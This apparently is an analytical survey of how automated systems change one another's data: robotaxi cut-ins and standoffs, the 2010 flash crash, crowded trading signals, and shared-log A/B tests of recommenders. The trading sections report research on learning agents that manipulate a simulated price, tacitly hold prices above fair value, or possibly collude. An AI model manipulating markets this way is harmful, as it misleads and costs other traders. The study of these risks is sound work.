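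The median gap between the car cutting in and the car behind it was 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it had a human driver. Among cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 metres for Waymos and 9.25 metres for human drivers, so speed alone does not explain the difference.

The two groups overlap a lot, however. The reported effect size (a Cliff's delta of −0.14) means that if one cut-in is picked at random from each group, the Waymo has the shorter gap only about 57% of the time. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous, were less common in front of Waymos (9.1% of cut-ins) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). Waymos had more short gaps only in the range from 5 to 10 metres, which held 58.9% of their cut-ins and 37.4% of those in front of human drivers.

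It is also hard to tell whether these drivers were exploiting the Waymo. The median car cutting in front of a Waymo was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for other cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret this as drivers closing in on the Waymo and expecting it to accommodate them. But a car that is already ahead and moving faster is widening the gap, so a short gap is less dangerous than it sounds. The study also recorded only the gaps that drivers accepted, and showing that they had become willing to accept shorter ones would require data on the gaps they rejected.

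At least one of the paper's figures also looks wrong. The paper gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest separation during a lane change in front of a Waymo, which is more than the median gap at entry. The smallest separation during a lane change cannot be larger than the gap at any moment within it.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners keep at least 2 metres of extra room where a neighbouring car might cut in. They acknowledge that Waymos already leave more room in front than human drivers do, and that this may let drivers cut in at short distances. If so, a larger buffer could lead to more cut-ins.

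### Following distances and all-way stops

Earlier studies mostly measured headway, the time gap a driver keeps behind the car in front. In 2019, Rahmati and colleagues had people follow an automated Chevrolet Bolt and found that they kept shorter headways than behind a human-driven car. Several later analyses of Waymo and Lyft logs also found shorter headways, according to the review in Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*. Rahmani and colleagues also report that Wen and colleagues, using Waymo data, found less volatile driving behind automated cars, but in another review, Alhuraish and colleagues report that the same paper found more volatile driving.

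Some experiments found no change in car-following. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, describe a field test by Soni and colleagues in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around an automated car but showed no significant difference in car-following. Jiao and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that the intersection study cites, doubt that the shorter headways in driving logs show a change in behaviour. They point to possible bias in the data that automated cars collect, differences between drivers, and the automated cars' own driving patterns. For example, a driver might follow a car more closely because it brakes gently and holds a steady speed, without noticing that it is automated.

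The intersection study is useful because it covers two makes of car. Rahmani and colleagues took logs from Waymos in six US cities and from a fleet of 20 Lyft test cars in Palo Alto, and kept only intersections with a stop sign on every approach, where drivers have to settle the order among themselves. They found about 2,600 encounters in which two vehicles passed through the point where their paths met within 10 seconds of each other. In 970 of these, one of the two vehicles was driverless. The table gives the average number of seconds between the first vehicle leaving that point and the second arriving.

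| Order | Waymo data, paths cross | Waymo data, paths merge | Lyft data, paths cross | Lyft data, paths merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human after human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Human after driverless car | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Driverless car after human | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |

The driverless cars left the most time, and the Lyfts left at least two seconds more than the Waymos. Human drivers followed a driverless car sooner than they followed another human. The difference ranged from a statistically insignificant 0.25 seconds for crossings after a Waymo to 1.3 seconds for merges after a Lyft. People may trust the cars or exploit them. The cars may also clear the intersection slowly, so that the next driver is already close when they leave.

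Human drivers also needed to brake harder to be sure of avoiding a collision when they went after a driverless car than when they went after another human. In merges, the braking needed averaged 0.89 m/s² after a Waymo and 0.58 m/s² after a human, both of which are gentle. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these drivers braked late because they could not tell whether the car would go or yield. If so, they were confused rather than exploiting the car, and the problem needs a different remedy.

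They also conclude that human drivers took advantage of Lyfts more often than of Waymos. They tracked which vehicle was on course to arrive first and whether the other one got ahead of it. In the Lyft data, but not in the Waymo data, this pattern differed significantly depending on whether the human or the driverless car ended up going first. However, the measured differences were not that far apart. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.13 for crossings and 0.15 for merges with Waymos, against 0.18 and 0.25 with Lyfts. With gaps of that size, the Waymo p-values, which are above 0.8, imply only a few dozen data points per group, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

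The braking figures are better evidence that the makes differ. A Lyft that crossed after a human driver needed to brake at 0.65 m/s² on average, about the same as a human in the same position, while a Waymo needed only 0.39 m/s². The cars drove in different cities, which may explain some of the difference. But if drivers do respond to each make according to how it drives, one company's logs are a poor guide to how people will treat another company's cars. Rahmani and colleagues worry that drivers who meet several makes will form inconsistent expectations and respond inappropriately.

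### Whether habits carry over from one make to another

These studies measured how people treat the car that is recording them, or other cars of the same make. If Waymo's caution leads drivers to cut in front of Waymos, that is self-induced shift. It becomes cross-system shift when a driver who learned the habit around Waymos also cuts in front of a Zoox.

How people drive behind a driverless car probably depends on whether they can recognise it. Chung and colleagues report that in field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. Rahmani and colleagues report that in the same work, only drivers who believed in the technology kept shorter headways. The reaction therefore seems to come more from drivers' opinions of driverless cars than from what the car does.

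Habits that people learn around one company's driverless cars would carry over unevenly to another's, because people have to recognize that a car is driverless. Waymos have conspicuous sensors on the roof and sides, and a Zoox is a box with no steering wheel, but a Tesla Model Y working as a robotaxi looks much like a privately owned one. Habits learned around Waymos might therefore show up in Zoox's data but mostly not in the Model Y's. None of the studies above tested this. A test would need records of how other drivers cut in front of one company's cars before and after another company launched in the same city.

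### Standoffs in Austin and San Francisco

Driverless cars can also cause trouble for one another even when human drivers don't change their behavior. The October 2026 standoff in Austin, described at the start, happened on a street with cars parked on both sides. According to 快科技, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on and the Cybercab got caught up in the standoff. Austin was then the only city where all three companies ran services, and Waymo had about 250 cars there. Herger mentions earlier two-car "duels" between robotaxis.

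Two driverless cars can block each other when they meet head-on on a street with room for only one. The street clears if one car goes while the other waits, and stays blocked if both go or both wait. If the cars are in mirror-image positions and follow the same fixed rule, they always make the same choice, so the street never clears.

Suppose instead that each car chooses afresh every few seconds, one going with probability p and the other with probability q. The chance that a given attempt clears the street is

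$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

When two drivers meet where only one can go at a time, an attempt succeeds if exactly one of them goes. Two drivers who each go half the time succeed on half of their attempts. If one car goes 90% of the time and the other 10%, they succeed on 82%. Two very cautious cars that each go 2% of the time succeed on only about 4%, so they need about 25 attempts on average. A cautious car can therefore work well among human drivers, who go ahead when it waits, but get stuck when it meets another car like itself. A forecasting model fitted to human drivers could make this worse. If it keeps predicting that the stationary car opposite is about to move, the planner will keep waiting.

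*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a deadlock between driverless cars as a circular wait, in which each car in a group has stopped for another in the same group. In the paper's example, a car going straight through an intersection and a car turning left have each stopped for the other. Traffic rules normally give priority to the car going straight, but that does not prevent the deadlock if both cars are cautious enough.

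Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that searches for deadlocks in a simulator by changing the cars' routes and start times, and ran it on two research driving systems. It produced about 188 deadlock scenarios, against about 59 for the best existing method. These counts measure how well the program provokes deadlocks, not how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. Every car in a test ran the same driving system, so deadlocks do not require cars from different makers. Cheng and colleagues add that deadlocks can occur even when the cars can communicate.

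The San Francisco jam of December 2025 points the same way, since all three cars were Waymos.

A third standoff had a simpler cause. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind it, according to a passenger whose posts Alvarez reports. The Cybercab was boxed in, and a human driver would have been too.

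The October standoff does not fit the symmetric problem neatly either. If one car pressed forward and another backed up, as the person filming described, the street should have cleared quickly. The third car may have been in the way, or the gap may have been too narrow for any car to pass. Neither Herger nor 快科技 quotes any of the three companies, and a video cannot show what the software was predicting.

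The companies could find out whether training data contributed to the standoff. Each car's logs should contain the forecasts it made for the others just before they stopped. If Waymo's forecasts were regularly wrong about Cybercabs but right about human drivers in equally tight spots, that would be good evidence of cross-system shift. Engineers could also rerun the scene in simulation with a realistic human driver in place of the Cybercab, to see whether the street clears. The strongest test would be to retrain the forecasting model on recorded meetings with robotaxis, change nothing else, and check whether the standoff still happens. If it does, the cause is more likely something like a rule against reversing or a slow response from remote staff.

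Waymo could also help by publishing how often its cars meet an oncoming vehicle on a narrow street and how often they get stuck, since it has both counts. If two Waymos get stuck as often as a Waymo and a Zoox do, then unfamiliarity with another maker's cars is not the main problem. Without such counts, a handful of videos cannot even show that driverless cars get stuck more often than human drivers.

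Meetings between two driverless cars will become much more common if the fleets keep growing. If driverless cars make up a share s of traffic and vehicles meet at random, then a share s² of all meetings are between two driverless cars. When s rises from 1% to 10%, these meetings go from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

### Simulations of traffic as the automated share rises

Yu, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that a traffic model trained on traffic with one share of driverless cars may fail at another, because following distances, reaction times and lane changes all vary with the share. No city yet has driverless cars as half its traffic, so researchers have to study high shares in simulation.

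Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, based their simulation on a standard car-following formula. They fitted it to more than 10 million four-second stretches of recorded traffic, with separate results for each combination of human and automated vehicles in front and behind. Automated cars kept longer headways than humans at 36 km/h and shorter ones at 72 and 108 km/h. Replacing all the human drivers in the simulation therefore lowered traffic flow at the low speed and raised it at the higher ones.

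More automated cars also made traffic less stable, especially when they drove in clusters. Lyu and colleagues simulated lines of 100 vehicles and measured how much a small change in the first vehicle's speed grew by the time it reached the last. At 36 km/h, in the worst mixes, it grew nearly 3.5-fold in the most unstable 5% of simulated lines. At 108 km/h, the growth stayed below 1.05-fold in every mix. Each car needs to amplify the change by only about 1.3% for it to grow 3.5-fold over a line of 100.

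A fleet could meet more stop-and-go traffic because other companies had added cars, even if every car drove as it always had. The size of the effect is uncertain because Lyu and colleagues left out lane changes, and they caution that their fitted values reflect the roads where the recordings were made as well as the way the cars drive.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 commuters who choose between two routes every day. With only human drivers, traffic settled into one of two stable patterns, with average trips of 53.1 or 65.9 seconds. The researchers then replaced some commuters with cars that keep learning, by trial and error, which route to take.

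Starting from the faster pattern, a single learning car soon found the best route with every algorithm tested. When ten cars learned at once, five of the seven algorithms failed to settle in runs of 8,000 simulated days, and the average trip lengthened to between 67 and 72 seconds. Some algorithms ran into trouble with as few as four learning cars. The cause, as the mathematics of shared retraining would suggest, is that each car's data depend on what the others are still learning.

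The other two algorithms did settle, with average trips of 54 and 57 seconds. But when the simulated humans could also change routes in response, both algorithms ended with trips of 70 seconds or more. This is a toy network, and an operator would be unlikely to let its cars experiment on real streets for years. Psarou and colleagues reply that simulators of human route choice are not yet good enough to train the cars safely off the road.

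Unlike the yielding game, simulations by Chung and colleagues gave a hopeful result, with cooperation increasing over time whatever the share of automated cars. The researchers first sorted the vehicles in 7,636 real lane changes from the Waymo dataset into cooperative and uncooperative ones, using features such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line. A larger share of the Waymos than of the other cars were cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in front of them. The researchers then estimated the benefit of each kind of behaviour from the same events and used these estimates to simulate many repeated encounters.

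One reason may be that drivers rarely had an incentive to exploit others. Only about 4% of the lane changes posed a social dilemma for the driver changing lanes, and about 11% for the driver behind. But these payoffs come from traffic with few driverless cars, so they may not hold once drivers have had years to learn how Waymos respond to aggressive driving. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

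Settling the disagreement would take records of the same places over several years, as the number of driverless cars grows and they and human drivers adjust to each other. According to the 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues, such data "currently do not exist at scale". Researchers who run simulations therefore have to assume how people will adapt. Psarou and colleagues, for instance, gave each human driver a 10% chance of switching to the other route.

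## Trading algorithms that trade against each other

Financial markets have detailed records of a kind that mixed traffic lacks. An electronic exchange logs the time, price and size of every trade, and regulators can often see which account made it. Markets are also the purest case of cross-system shift, because a share has no traded price or volume until someone trades it, whereas a street is there even without robotaxis.

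Algorithms do much of the trading in stock and currency markets. High-frequency traders use software that buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely holds anything for long. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* gives 2016 estimates that they accounted for about 55% of share trading in the United States and 40% in Europe. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms drove 92% of currency trading in 2019. The prices and volumes that one algorithm takes in therefore result largely from other algorithms' trades.

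### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the plunge to a program selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the two agencies' 2010 report at length and use the exchange's records to study how the fast traders behaved.

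At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume from the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if high volume means many willing buyers, because a large sale then moves the price less.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the fall, according to the regulators, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Kyle (2014) calls this "hot potato" trading in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Each of these trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster, even though high volume did not mean there were many willing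 buyers.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Let B be the volume per minute from trading unrelated to the program, and suppose each contract that the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, including the passes between fast traders. Volume in minute t is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

If m is 1, volume settles about 10% above B. If m is 5, it settles 82% above B, so the program sells almost twice as fast as its owner would have expected from B alone. If m is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell. Nobody can measure m from the trading record, because the record doesn't show which trades would have happened without the program.

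The program sold much faster than it would have on a normal day. In the three days before the crash, E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9% of that volume, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The program took about 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. But bad news about European government debt had made trading heavy all day, so not all of the extra volume came from the feedback.

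By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and when it resumed, prices stabilised and began to rise. The disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

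### The dispute over the cause

The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about seven minutes, roughly twice as fast as before, while prices were recovering. Its speed alone therefore cannot explain the crash. The number of ready buyers must also have mattered, and the pause seems to have given them time to return.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified the 16 most active that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. These accounts made up 34% of volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. The second-by-second relation between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the previous days, but it changed for slower market makers,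 who also trade on both sides of the market.

An earlier draft, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), put more blame on the fast traders, concluding that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two versions' findings are compatible. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further. A trading rule that does little harm on a calm day can do a lot of harm when hardly anyone is buying.

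Others emphasise different causes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program did not push prices down directly because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, however, found in a paper also called *The Flash Crash* that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. They also argue that the usual link between E-mini prices and those of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of one-sided trading hours before the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large sell orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had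 already said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

The program's rule and the jump in volume are undisputed, but how much of the fall came from the feedback between them is unsettled. The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the crash is not an example of a learning system failing on unfamiliar data. But it shows how other algorithms can change what an input means. The same kind of change could mislead a model that had learned from years of data that high volume means many buyers.

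### When too many traders use the same signal

A trading signal is a measurement that predicts returns, such as how cheap a share is relative to the company's profits. If many traders use the same signal to choose which shares to buy, they push up the prices of those shares and leave less profit for later buyers. The relation between the signal and later returns then weakens, which is concept shift.

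Signals also fail because of overfitting. A researcher who tests 1,000 useless signals at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 that seem to work, but these stop working on new data even if nobody trades on them. A trader who sees profits vanish cannot easily tell overfitting from crowding.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) separates overfitting from the effect of traders acting on a signal. It compares returns on 97 published predictors in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication. Overfitting should already lower returns in the middle period, when few traders know about the signal. Returns were 26% lower in that period than in the original one, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original study would thus earn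 about 0.74% before publication and 0.42% after it.

McLean and Pontiff attribute the additional 32-percentage-point drop to investors who learned of the signals from the publications. They treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some investors may have seen the research early. Trading also became cheaper over the decades they studied, which could have weakened many signals regardless of publication.

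*Anomalies across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) studied 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found that the signals' returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. If the original results had been mostly overfitting, the signals should have failed abroad too. The paper suggests that barriers to trading keep investors from exploiting the signals elsewhere. Neither study separates algorithms from human traders, so the decline measures their combined effect.

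### The quantitative funds' losses of August 2007

Crowding also makes traders vulnerable to one another's sales. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares using statistical models suddenly lost large sums. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind on real prices. Each day, the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better.

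The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund that borrowed to hold four times the exposure would have lost about 25% by Thursday night. If it stayed in the market, it would have ended Friday down about 7%, but a fund that had to sell out on Thursday would have missed the rebound.

Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. This moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of them had to sell too. The fast rebound fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies, which would have lowered prices for longer.

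Borrowing can turn one such sale into a chain. Suppose each fund holds shares worth L times its own money and sells whenever a loss pushes that ratio up. After prices fall by a fraction r, it must sell a fraction (L − 1)r of its original holdings to restore the ratio. If selling a fraction s of all the funds' holdings lowers prices by ks, each fall leads to another that is

$$k(L-1)$$

times as large. With k = 0.2 and L = 4, the multiplier is 0.6, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 2.5% in total. With L = 7 it is 1.2, and the falls get bigger until the funds run out of shares or other buyers step in.

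The gradual decay of signals may have made the losses worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds responded to shrinking returns by borrowing more. If so, crowding first reduced profits and then, through the extra borrowing, increased the damage from a forced sale. Quick retraining would not have helped, because a model fitted only to the data from Tuesday to Thursday would have reversed its bets and then lost money in Friday's rebound.

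### Two learning agents that sell the same share

The 2010 selling program could not learn, and the 2007 funds used models that people had mostly designed in advance. Lillo and Macrì simulated two traders learning at the same time. Both traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring a higher reward. General theory about whether learning settles into stable behaviour offers little guidance here, because the agents are neural networks.

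Each agent has 100 shares, initially priced at $10 each, and must sell them within ten steps. Every share that either agent sells lowers the price by $0.001 for the rest of the game. An agent also receives $0.002 less per share for each share it sells in the current step. Each agent sees only the time, its own remaining shares and the latest price, so it can detect the other agent only through the price.

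If both agents sell 10 shares per step, each receives about $11 less than the $1,000 its shares were worth at the start. No other pair of schedules has a lower combined cost. But each agent would gain by selling sooner, before the other's sales lower the price. At the Nash equilibrium, both therefore sell early, and each receives less than if both had sold 10 shares per step.

Lillo and Macrì trained pairs of agents for 5,000 rounds and tested them for 2,500 more. They did 20 runs at each of three levels of random price movement. With almost no random movement, most pairs had average costs between those of the Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum, and with more movement, roughly half did. In many of the other runs, one agent sold quickly at a lower cost while the other sold slowly at a higher one.

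The training method could have pushed the agents towards even selling, because during exploration they drew their actions from around an even schedule, which is also the joint optimum. Lillo and Macrì therefore repeated the experiment with exploration centred on the Nash schedule, and the agents still moved towards even selling.

The paper's Nash benchmark doesn't match the simulated market, though. Its formula assumes that each agent's temporary effect on the price also applies to the other agent, which isn't the case in the simulation. The benchmark sells about 19 shares in the first step. If both agents sell at the same moment in each step, the simulation's price rules instead give an equilibrium in which each sells about 34 shares first and then two-thirds as many in each later step, at a cost of about $12. The agents may therefore have departed further from equilibrium than the paper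 reports.

Low joint costs do not show that the agents were colluding. Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for strategies that punish a partner who stops cooperating, and Lillo and Macrì found no clear evidence of punishment. They cite other work that attributes similar results to poor exploration. Other traders could lose even without collusion, because when the two agents sell more slowly, the price takes longer to reflect how much they want to sell.

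In a further test, of distribution shift, agents trained with little random price movement faced a lot of it, or the reverse, and largely kept the selling patterns from training. Selling patterns that agents learn against each other may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. However, the agents could not learn during the test, and each faced the same rival as in training, so the test does not show how an agent would do against an unfamiliar one. The simulation also leaves out others who might respond to the sales, such as a third trader who notices the pattern and sells first.

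### A proof that learning can inflate prices

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics instead of simulation to study a market with two learners. A market maker sets how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and a market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Each represents one whole side of the market. Each owns shares and cash and learns to increase their total value at current prices.

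Foscari and colleagues compare the market price with the price that the same outside shocks would have produced if trades had no effect. Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, each purchase raises the price by 2% and each sale lowers it by 1%. The average change per round in the logarithm of the ratio between the two prices is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1.02) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(0.99) \approx 0.0049$$

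After 100 rounds, the market price would typically be about 63% above the comparison price, and the gap would keep growing.

Learning can lead to such an outcome because both agents own shares. In each round, an agent's expected gain equals the expected price rise times the number of shares it holds, so both gain on paper when purchases move the price more than sales do. Foscari and colleagues prove that a standard learning method, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its expected gain, brings the pair into the overpricing region in finite time. The agents don't need to communicate. The incentive remains if they try to maximize long-run wealth instead of the next round's gain.

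These gains exist only on paper. The agents value their shares at the latest price and never have to sell them all, though doing so would push that price down. The model also rules out short selling, a way to profit from a fall in a share's price. Foscari and colleagues justify this by noting that short positions cancel out across the whole market. But in a real market, traders who thought a share was 63% too expensive would have a strong reason to short it, and their sales would tend to lower its price. The theorem therefore identifies an incentive that real traders may share, but it doesn't show that real prices would keep drifting upwards.

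### Learning to manipulate a price

An algorithm can also profit by moving a price on purpose. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that starts and ends with no shares, so it can profit only from how its own trades move the price.

In the simulated market, a trade of size v moves the price in proportion to $v^{0.1}$. If a one-share trade moves the price by one unit, buying one share at a time for 20 steps raises it by 20 units, but selling all 20 shares at once lowers it by only about 1.35 units. A separate cost that grows with the square of each trade's size keeps the profitable trades small.

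After 500 practice rounds, the agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct form of the price rule but had to estimate its parameters from simulated orders. When random price movement was moderate, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit. The conventional method lost money on average with 500 simulated orders, and with 5,000 it made a smaller profit than the agent. When random price movement was lowest, the conventional method did better than the agent if it had the larger sample.

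However, the middle level is less than a fifth of the level Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from real Microsoft share prices. At the realistic level, neither the learning agent nor the conventional method made a significant profit. The exponent of 0.1 also makes manipulation unusually easy. Foscari and colleagues use 0.5, citing a large body of measurements. With that exponent and the other settings unchanged, the best profit from buying equal amounts for 20 steps and then selling would be about a fiftieth as large.

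It is also unclear how much the agent discovered. The reward, as the paper states it, rises with the amount bought in a step, up to a point. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. An agent that had learned only to keep trading in one direction until the rules forced it to close its position would behave the same way.

The price in this simulated market follows a fixed rule, and no other trader learns. The simulation therefore cannot show how other algorithms would respond to the rising price in a real market. They might join in, which would make manipulation more profitable, or they might learn to detect the pattern and trade against it.

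### How much trading uses learning systems

The large percentages for algorithmic trading at the start of this section include all automated trading, even by programs as simple as the one from 2010. They give little indication of how many trading programs learn from data, and even less of how many keep learning while they trade.

Surveys by supervisors give only a rough idea of how much AI is used in trading. In *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 75% of the firms they surveyed used AI. Of the uses reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures also cover uses outside trading, such as fraud checks and customer service. The percentages of uses count each one equally, regardless of how much money it handles, although one autonomous trading system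 at a large firm could matter more than hundreds of chatbots.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that firms using similar models could end up with similar positions and sell together under stress. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee presented both as future risks. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, raise the related concern that systems which keep adapting are harder to validate.

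A more useful survey would ask what share of each firm's orders comes from models fitted to data, how often the firm refits them, and whether the models can change without human approval. Regulators could then check whether models at different firms react similarly to the same events.

### Why past prices are a poor test

Traders usually test a strategy by running it on past prices, which they call backtesting. In the earlier notation, $D_i(\theta_i, \theta_j)$ is the distribution of trader i's data when traders i and j use models $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$. A backtest estimates the first of these losses, but the trader will face the second:

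$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_i(\varnothing,\,\theta_j)}\,\ell_i(\theta_i; z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_i(\theta_i,\,\theta_j')}\,\ell_i(\theta_i; z)$$

The past prices come from a market without the new strategy (hence the $\varnothing$), in which the rival used its old model $\theta_j$. Once the strategy is live, the rival may be using a new model $\theta_j'$, perhaps adopted in response to the strategy. More years of past prices make the first estimate more precise but do not bring it closer to the second.

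Holding back the most recent data for testing, a standard guard against overfitting, does not solve this either. A fund that had tested its strategy on prices up to July 2007 could have fitted its model well and still missed how many other funds held the same shares. The danger was that these funds would all sell, and they had not yet done so.

More detailed replays help with part of the problem. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) trained market makers for Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, by replaying orders from 417 real markets through software that matches buyers with sellers. New orders can trade with the recorded ones, which exposes a market maker to the risk, understated in cruder simulations, that its offers will be accepted mostly by better-informed traders. The recorded traders still cannot react to the market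 maker, just as replayed cars in driving simulators cannot react to a new car. None of Lejmi's designs had a positive average result on markets kept out of training.

Simulators with artificial traders can react to an agent's trades, but Lejmi points out that what the agent learns is only as good as their imitation of real traders.

A pilot that trades a small amount of real money draws real reactions from the market, but perhaps too few. Suppose price effects grow with the square root of the order size, the rule that Foscari and colleagues use. If a purchase of 100 shares raises the price paid by 1 cent a share, a purchase of 10,000 shares raises it by 10 cents. If the signal is worth 5 cents a share, the pilot earns 4 cents a share and the full-size strategy loses 5. The pilot may also be too small for rivals to notice, in which case they have no reason to adapt until the firm scales up.

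## Recommendation and search systems that shape each other's data

A recommender is a system that chooses which songs, videos or products to show each person. People can click only on what they see, so the system's records contain no reactions to anything it left out. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the system chooses what people see, their reactions become new training data, and small distortions compound over time. Fybish and Susnjak point to the same pattern in lending, where a bank's later data cover only the loans it approved.

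Suppose two songs are equally good, and 10% of the people who see either one play it. A recommender shows song A 900 times and song B 100 times, so it logs about 90 plays of A and 10 of B. A model that ranks songs by number of plays will put A far above B and show it even more. Dividing plays by showings removes that error, but the estimate for B is still about three times as uncertain, and a song that was never shown has no estimate.

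If a second recommender shows A 100 times and B 900 times, and both systems' records go into one log, each song will have about 100 plays. The first recommender's next version will then treat the songs alike, even though nobody changed how the first recommender works. This is covariate shift, because B appears more often in the log but people who see it play it at the same rate.

Researchers first studied the feedback loop mostly in simulation. In 2018, Chaney and colleagues simulated it with synthetic data and found that it made people's experiences more alike, according to *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020). *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, cites several simulations in which popular items became more popular and unpopular items became less popular. These simulations show that the loop can have such effects, but they don't measure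 how strong the effects are on a real platform.

### Two recommenders in one test

Companies usually compare recommenders with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest get the old one. Both versions commonly keep learning from one shared log during the test. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). Each version's performance depends partly on data that the other produced, so the test misstates how either would do alone. With the company as the unit, this is self-induced shift. But because the company can assign users to versions at random, such tests offer some of the best chances to measure how one recommender changes another's data.

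An invented example shows how a test can pick the wrong winner. Half of all listeners like an old song and 60% like a new one, but by bad luck only one of the new song's first four listeners liked it. Version G always plays the song with the better record so far. Version E does the same 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two songs at random. The table gives the long-run share of listeners who like what they hear.

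| | Version G | Version E | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version alone | 50% | 59.5% | E |
| Both versions sharing a log | 60% | 59.5% | G |

Alone, G never plays the new song again, so it never corrects its mistake. E's random picks soon correct the song's record, and E then plays the song 95% of the time. When the two share a log, G gets the correction without making any random picks. If the company launches G based on this evidence, G will do well with this song but may stop playing the next good song that has an unlucky start.

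Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that, under fairly general conditions, a test comparing two versions of an algorithm picks the worse one when they share data. When a version that explores too little runs alone, its total expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a version that explores enough, that loss stays below a fixed limit. The test can pick the worse version only if that version is worse because it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the better version.

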